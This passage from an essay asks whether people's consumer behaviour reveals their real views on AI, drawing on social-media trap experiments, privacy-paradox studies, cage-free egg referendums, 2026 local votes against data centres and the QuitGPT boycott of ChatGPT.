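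Wanting everyone to take a four-week break from a platform is also different from wanting to get rid of it. While 60% of TikTok users would have had everyone leave for four weeks, only 33% wanted a world without TikTok. Some of the 60% may have wanted only a temporary break.

People choosing for everyone might be expressing a dislike of technology companies. To check this, the researchers asked users of map apps such as Google Maps the same questions. Students valued these apps whether they were choosing for themselves or for everyone, and only 5% wanted a world without them. They did value the apps less when choosing for everyone, so dislike of technology companies or of phones may have played some part, but the fall was significantly larger for Instagram.

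In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) favour rules against features that make it worse to be a non-user, such as hiding comments from people without an account. A company in this kind of market can attract customers by making things worse for non-users, without improving its product. The economists don't conclude that governments should ban social media for adults. They point out that many students benefit from the platforms and that older adults may fear missing out less. Some of the four economists founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem they describe.

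### People who left Facebook alone

Fear of missing out is a prediction about what leaving would be like, and people can get it wrong. In 2018, economists at Stanford and New York University tested this by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They first asked 2,844 users what payment they would need, and the median was $100, according to the first version of *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019). They then picked some of these users at random to deactivate their accounts, and checked that they did.

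In the four weeks before the midterm elections, people who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. The published version of *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that they knew less about the news but were less politically polarised, and that their well-being improved. When they were free to return, they used Facebook much less than before. The payment they wanted for deactivating it again had fallen by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*.

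These people had used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day, yet it seems to have been worth less to them than they thought. Daily users may have no experience of doing without a product, so their long experience of using it may not be a good reason to give their choices extra weight. The same will soon be true of people who open ChatGPT every morning.

The experiment gives the critics only modest support, however. A 14% reduction from $100 leaves $86, still a lot for four weeks of a free website. Allcott and colleagues wrote in the first version's abstract that Facebook still produced "substantial consumer surplus", but in the published abstract they stressed that the usual measures may overstate it. Both readings are reasonable. According to Stanford Magazine, the participants had said they were willing to deactivate, so they may have been less attached to Facebook than most daily users.

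This experiment also raises a difficulty for the study of TikTok and Instagram. The people who left Facebook felt better for it, even though most of their friends stayed. If students would also feel better, their fear of missing out is partly mistaken, and they could escape by trying a month without the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues allow that the harm of being left out could come from misperceptions. But students in 2023 may depend on Instagram more than adults depended on Facebook in 2018.

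### Giving away privacy

The best experimental evidence for the industry's side is about privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) report on an experiment they built into the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of MIT students. They released their first results in 2017. They found that people who say they care about privacy gave up private data quite easily for convenience, for small incentives, or after reading something reassuring but irrelevant. Small incentives also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Explaining the trade-offs did not bring students' choices into line with what they said they wanted.

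Many studies have found a gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their choices, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In a German experiment, two online shops sold the same DVDs, but one charged a euro less and asked for the customer's date of birth and monthly income. Almost everybody bought from the cheaper shop, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information. In another study, people rated the scanning of their Gmail messages 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for an email service that didn't scan messages.

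These results should worry anyone who relies on polls about AI. The shoppers could have had more privacy for one euro, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain their choices. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may likewise be sincere but unwilling to give up much. On this evidence, few people would pay extra for a chatbot whose maker had promised never to build superintelligence.

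In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the law professor Solove (2021) denies that there is a paradox. He is responding to an argument very like Andreessen's, that people's behaviour shows how little they value privacy and that governments should therefore regulate it less. Solove replies that the shoppers were judging one risk in one situation, while the survey questions were about privacy in general. The shoppers told their income to a shop that had to obey European data-protection law, and may have thought this was unlikely to harm them. For example, a woman who gives a shop her address for a dollar would not sell it to a stalker. People can also value a right they choose not to use, because it matters to others.

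He adds that nobody could protect their own privacy even if they tried, because thousands of organisations combine and analyse personal data in ways customers can't foresee. Giving up is therefore rational.

Much of this applies to AI. But Solove defends people's general attitudes so thoroughly that it is hard to see what behaviour could count against them. He also mostly infers that the shoppers saw little risk, without evidence of what they were thinking. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, goes further by running an online field experiment and attributes the apparent inconsistency to people's uncertainty about the risks.

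The MIT experiment also gives reason to doubt that behaviour reveals preferences. The researchers listed the wallets in a random order, and the order affected which one students adopted. If people's choices depend on what is at the top of the screen, then adopting a product is weak evidence that they prefer it to the alternatives. Athey and colleagues conclude that safeguards relying on informing customers and letting them choose are unlikely to work, not that people need no protection.

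The shoppers could get the privacy they said they wanted by going to the other shop, so their choice was fair evidence of how much they wanted it. Chatbot users who oppose superintelligence have no such option. The privacy experiments therefore suggest that people would sacrifice less than they say, but not that they would be indifferent if they could choose.

### Asking the same questions about chatbots

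The three questions about TikTok would work for chatbots with few changes. A student would be in a trap if she wanted $60 to give up chatbots for a month while her classmates kept them, and $30 if her classmates had been asked to give them up too, but would pay $10 for the whole university to stop. Another student who wanted $60, $58 and $55 in the same three situations would simply find chatbots useful. Both students would give the same answer to the first question, so that answer alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them.

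It is unclear which student is more typical. Most people use chatbots to look things up and to write, which makes chatbots more like Google Maps than Instagram. Unlike Google Maps, though, chatbots could leave students who don't use them with worse grades than classmates who do, so the trap could work through competition even if nobody feared missing out socially. Status seems to work similarly. In a survey that Bursztyn and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it.

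An experiment on chatbots would need to differ from the one on social media in several ways:

- **Timing.** The TikTok and Instagram studies took place in the summer holidays. Students would feel the disadvantage of giving up chatbots alone most strongly in term time, with graded work due.
- **The group.** Participants estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students, so a campus was a reasonable stand-in for their social circle. But students compete for jobs with graduates from everywhere, and a pause on one campus would remove only part of the pressure to use AI.
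- **Real stakes.** Researchers could use a single course or hall of residence, where they could actually recruit two-thirds of the students and carry out the choice.
- **Checking.** Screenshots can show that somebody has stopped opening TikTok. They can't easily show that somebody has avoided AI in search results and word processors.

Even a perfect version would only compare a world in which everyone has chatbots with one in which nobody does. Many people who worry about AI want to keep the chatbots and slow the development of more advanced AI. Bursztyn and colleagues asked a similar question about phones, and found that 91% of iPhone owners and 94% of non-owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Evidently, owning an iPhone didn't mean wanting new models at Apple's pace. But the question was hypothetical and mentioned no downside to slower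 releases. People lose little by waiting an extra year for a slightly better camera, while slower AI development could delay something they need.

With a company's help, researchers could test this on chatbots with real stakes. They could have students choose whether their whole campus gets each new model as it comes out or keeps today's model for a year, with money attached to one of the options. If most heavy users gave up money to have everyone wait, that would be much better evidence of what they think about the pace of AI than user numbers or a poll. If most would wait only if paid, the industry could fairly say that its customers want faster progress.

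That would still be a choice about products. Researchers cannot let a campus decide whether superintelligence is built, so a survey in the form of a referendum is still the best available method for studying that question.

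## Votes that run against what people buy

Nobody can run a trial referendum on superintelligence, but American states and towns vote on other products, and people sometimes vote to ban things they buy. Votes are actions too, so anyone who trusts actions over polls has to explain these votes.

Economists have studied this mostly with eggs. In November 2008, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which outlawed small cages for egg-laying hens. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, notes that voters banned a method used to produce food they routinely bought. By Lusk's figures, 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from small cages, and the rest were cage-free. Nationally, specialty eggs of all kinds made up 3.8% of the market in January 2010, according to Bovay and Sumner (2013).

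Massachusetts voters passed a similar measure in 2016 with about 78% of the vote. Two years later, about 63% of California voters backed Proposition 12, which went further than Proposition 2 by banning the sale of eggs from caged hens. This restricted what the voters themselves could buy, as well as how California's farmers kept hens. According to a 2022 NC State newsletter that used supermarket scanner data, 14% of the eggs Californians ate were cage-free.

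The vote-buy gap is the share of people who vote to ban a product minus the share who had already stopped buying it. For eggs in California, the gap was 53 to 58 percentage points in 2008 and roughly 49 points in 2018. These figures are approximate because sales data show how many eggs were sold, not how many people bought them.

Switching to cage-free eggs would have cost each Californian only about $25 a year. Bovay and Sumner cite an estimate that cage-free white eggs cost about $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a premium of 56%, and Californians eat about 300 eggs a year each. Most voters then made the premium compulsory, although most shoppers had chosen not to pay it.

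### Why people ban the eggs they buy

The gap between votes and purchases may exist because voters and shoppers are different people. Vegans, for example, vote but don't buy eggs. But they can't explain much of the gap, since 94% of American households buy eggs, according to industry research cited by the trade news site WATTAgNet. The people who buy the cheapest eggs may also tend not to vote, which is harder to rule out.

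Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, avoided this problem by having the same people shop and vote, with real food and real money. Each participant chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, and nothing. Groups of about five or fifty participants then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their members. If the ban passed, everyone in the group chose again from the remaining options.

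In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of the people who chose a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. They had seen the price of the cage-free cookie and turned it down, so they knew the cost. Someone who saw only the sales figures would have concluded that these people were happy with caged eggs.

Shoppers may not know what they are buying. Somebody who assumes her eggs are already cage-free can vote for a ban without contradicting herself. The researchers tested this by telling some participants clearly which eggs were in which cookie. Even then, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the cage-free cookie's share of purchases. The published paper claims qualified support for this explanation, while a thesis on the same experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any explanation. Ignorance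 probably explains some of the gap, but much of it remains unexplained.

The externality explanation is the most attractive in theory. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so a Californian who switched alone would have spent $25 a year to get about one hen out of a small cage. Under a ban on sales, she would spend the same $25 and about 40 million hens would leave small cages. A person who cares a little about each hen could sensibly refuse to switch alone and still vote for the ban. The same reasoning led the town of 1,000 people to ban a product that everyone used.

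If this were the main reason, people should support a ban more strongly when it covers more people. But in the experiment, the gap was larger in the small groups than in the large ones, the opposite of what Lusk had predicted.

The result also counts against Brennan and Lomasky's explanation that people vote for noble causes because one vote almost never matters. In a group of five, one person's vote decides the outcome up to 37.5% of the time, compared with at most about 11% in a group of fifty. If the explanation were right, people's votes should have matched their purchases more closely in small groups, but they didn't.

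The test is weaker evidence against the externality explanation. Banning a cookie for fifty people instead of five makes little difference to hens, and participants may not have thought about the numbers. In the study of birds and oil ponds, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Even in a group of five, a ban changed what the other four could eat, which buying a different cookie could not do.

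The last explanation, that voters expect somebody else to pay, is the most useful to a defender of the industry, because it implies that people will give up less than their votes suggest. Glynn Tonsor, one of Lusk's co-authors, called Proposition 2 an unfunded mandate. Voters required farmers to use costlier methods, although shoppers had already shown that they wouldn't pay enough to cover them. In the experiment, 22% to 43% of the people who had bought a cookie before the ban, depending on the version, bought none at the higher price afterwards. A farmer would have lost those sales.

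Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people online about hypothetical causes that they could support with their own money, through government action, or both. Most chose a combination. Between 10% and 25% of Americans approve of public action on a cause but would not donate to it, according to *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the AAEA, an economists' professional association. Even these people may not expect others to pay for them, because someone who won't donate alone may be willing to pay a tax that everyone pays. Californians passed a stricter law than Proposition 2 by almost the same margin, after living with Proposition 2 since it took effect in 2015. Voters who had been surprised by the cost would probably have been more reluctant the second time.

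The experiment rules out the explanation that voters and shoppers are different people. It gives some support to ignorance as an explanation and little to the others. Lusk and his co-authors are left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, much as Sagoff argued about consumers and citizens. This describes the gap more than it explains it, and Lusk admits that it may not be intellectually satisfying.

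### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on something much closer to AI, the construction of data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict it in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The one measure that opponents lost was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial developments. Overall, 77% of voters voted against data centres, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

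| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centres on about 14,000 acres of city land | Nearly 71% no |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voters' approval for plans worth over $450 million at a former General Motors site | 62.82% yes (unofficial) |
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Support future data centres (advisory) | 83.27% no |
| Joliet, Illinois | City council should approve AI data centres (advisory) | Nearly 80% no |
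| Bloomington, Illinois | Pause very large data centres (advisory) | 77.5% yes |

The Nevada result comes from Heath (2026), *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*, the Wisconsin result from Schulz (2026), *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, and the three Illinois results from Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. The Illinois votes were advisory, so their results are more like very large polls. The measures elsewhere were binding. Five Ohio communities voted to ban data centres outright, and four others voted to ban those that use more than 25 megawatts.

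Many of these voters must also use AI. If the places that voted resemble the country, where 65% of adults used a chatbot weekly in May, then at least 42% of the voters both use a chatbot every week and voted against data centres. This fits Annenberg's finding that heavy users oppose a local data centre about as often as other people do. Data centres also run social media and streaming television, so nearly everyone who voted used data centres in some way.

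The 77% probably overstates opposition in the country as a whole. Citizens' initiatives put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and people are more likely to organise one where a developer has already angered them. But the figure is not far above what polls find in wider populations, so on this subject, at least, people voted much as they told pollsters they felt. In a Nevada exit poll, 69% opposed building a new data centre in their community, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

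The votes are weak evidence of what people think of AI, because the campaigns were mostly about other issues. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney adds utility bills and air pollution. In Boulder City, opponents talked about water and power, and supporters talked about replacing the revenue from expiring solar leases. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more openness about data centres, told Schulz that voters were tired of learning about projects "way after the fact". Janesville's measure covers any plan above the price limit, so a resident with no opinion of AI could have voted for it to get a say over the old car plant.

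Some voters surely had AI in mind as well. One reader commenting on Miller's post wrote that data centres are tied to a technology that threatens many people's livelihoods. But the ballots didn't record whether people were voting over AI or their electricity bills, and the vote wasn't on whether anybody should build superintelligence. The polls on the Sanders-Casar proposal are much better evidence on that question, although nobody has voted on the proposal itself.

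Voters also gave up less than they would under a national ban. A town that turns away a data centre loses jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use ChatGPT, which will run on servers elsewhere. If every town did the same, chatbots would become slower, more expensive or worse, an outcome that was not on any ballot. The egg measures are stronger evidence in this respect, because Proposition 12 covered every egg on sale in the state, so voters could not ban the cages and still buy the cheap eggs.

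Boulder City also shows how little the choice of a representative can reveal about voters' views on a single issue. The same voters who rejected data centres by 71% re-elected Joe Hardy, a mayor who had said he was open to one, with about 77% of the vote. Adam Schultheis, who built his council campaign on opposing data centres, finished third in a race for two seats. An analysis by the news site Heatmap, which Heath cites, found that communities fighting data centres mostly kept voting for the same parties as before. Hardy had voted to put the question on the ballot, and people presumably liked him for other reasons. His re-election did not show consent to data centres, because voters had to accept or reject him as a whole, as people do with a ChatGPT subscription.

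### Leaving ChatGPT

Users who object to an AI company can also stop using its products. The best-documented campaign to organise this is QuitGPT, which began in January 2026 after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump. Its organisers reported more than 17,000 sign-ups early on, but TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes that number as hard to verify.

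The campaign grew much faster at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and within hours OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), QuitGPT accused OpenAI of permitting "killer robots and mass surveillance". Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic wanted.

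Americans reacted immediately. On 28 February, they uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often than usual, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Downloads dropped 13%, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports, and Claude replaced ChatGPT as the top app in the United States. This is good evidence that some users disapproved of a company strongly enough to leave it. But Claude's rise suggests that many of them kept using AI and moved to another company that is developing increasingly capable systems.

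By early March, QuitGPT claimed that 2.5 million people had taken part in its boycott, but that total included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had quit, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

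Ordinary cancellations are also very common. Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that the data cover 174 million consumers and that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four companies, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

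A company that steadily loses half of its subscribers in a year loses about 5.6% of them every month. OpenAI had 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so if its customers elsewhere behave like Americans, about 2.8 million would leave in an ordinary month. That is more people than QuitGPT counted, even including those who only shared a post. Most people who cancel are probably not protesting, since customers can easily switch when a rival releases a better model.

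The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing. QuitGPT was still urging people to delete the app in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). In July, the marketer Sam Makwana wrote of a drop in paid subscriptions in *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026), but by December ChatGPT had far more subscribers than in February. Some of the people who left in February may have stayed away, but newcomers have more than replaced them.

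Californians had hardly boycotted caged eggs when they voted to ban the cages. The small size of the AI boycott therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the public's fear of AI is shallow.
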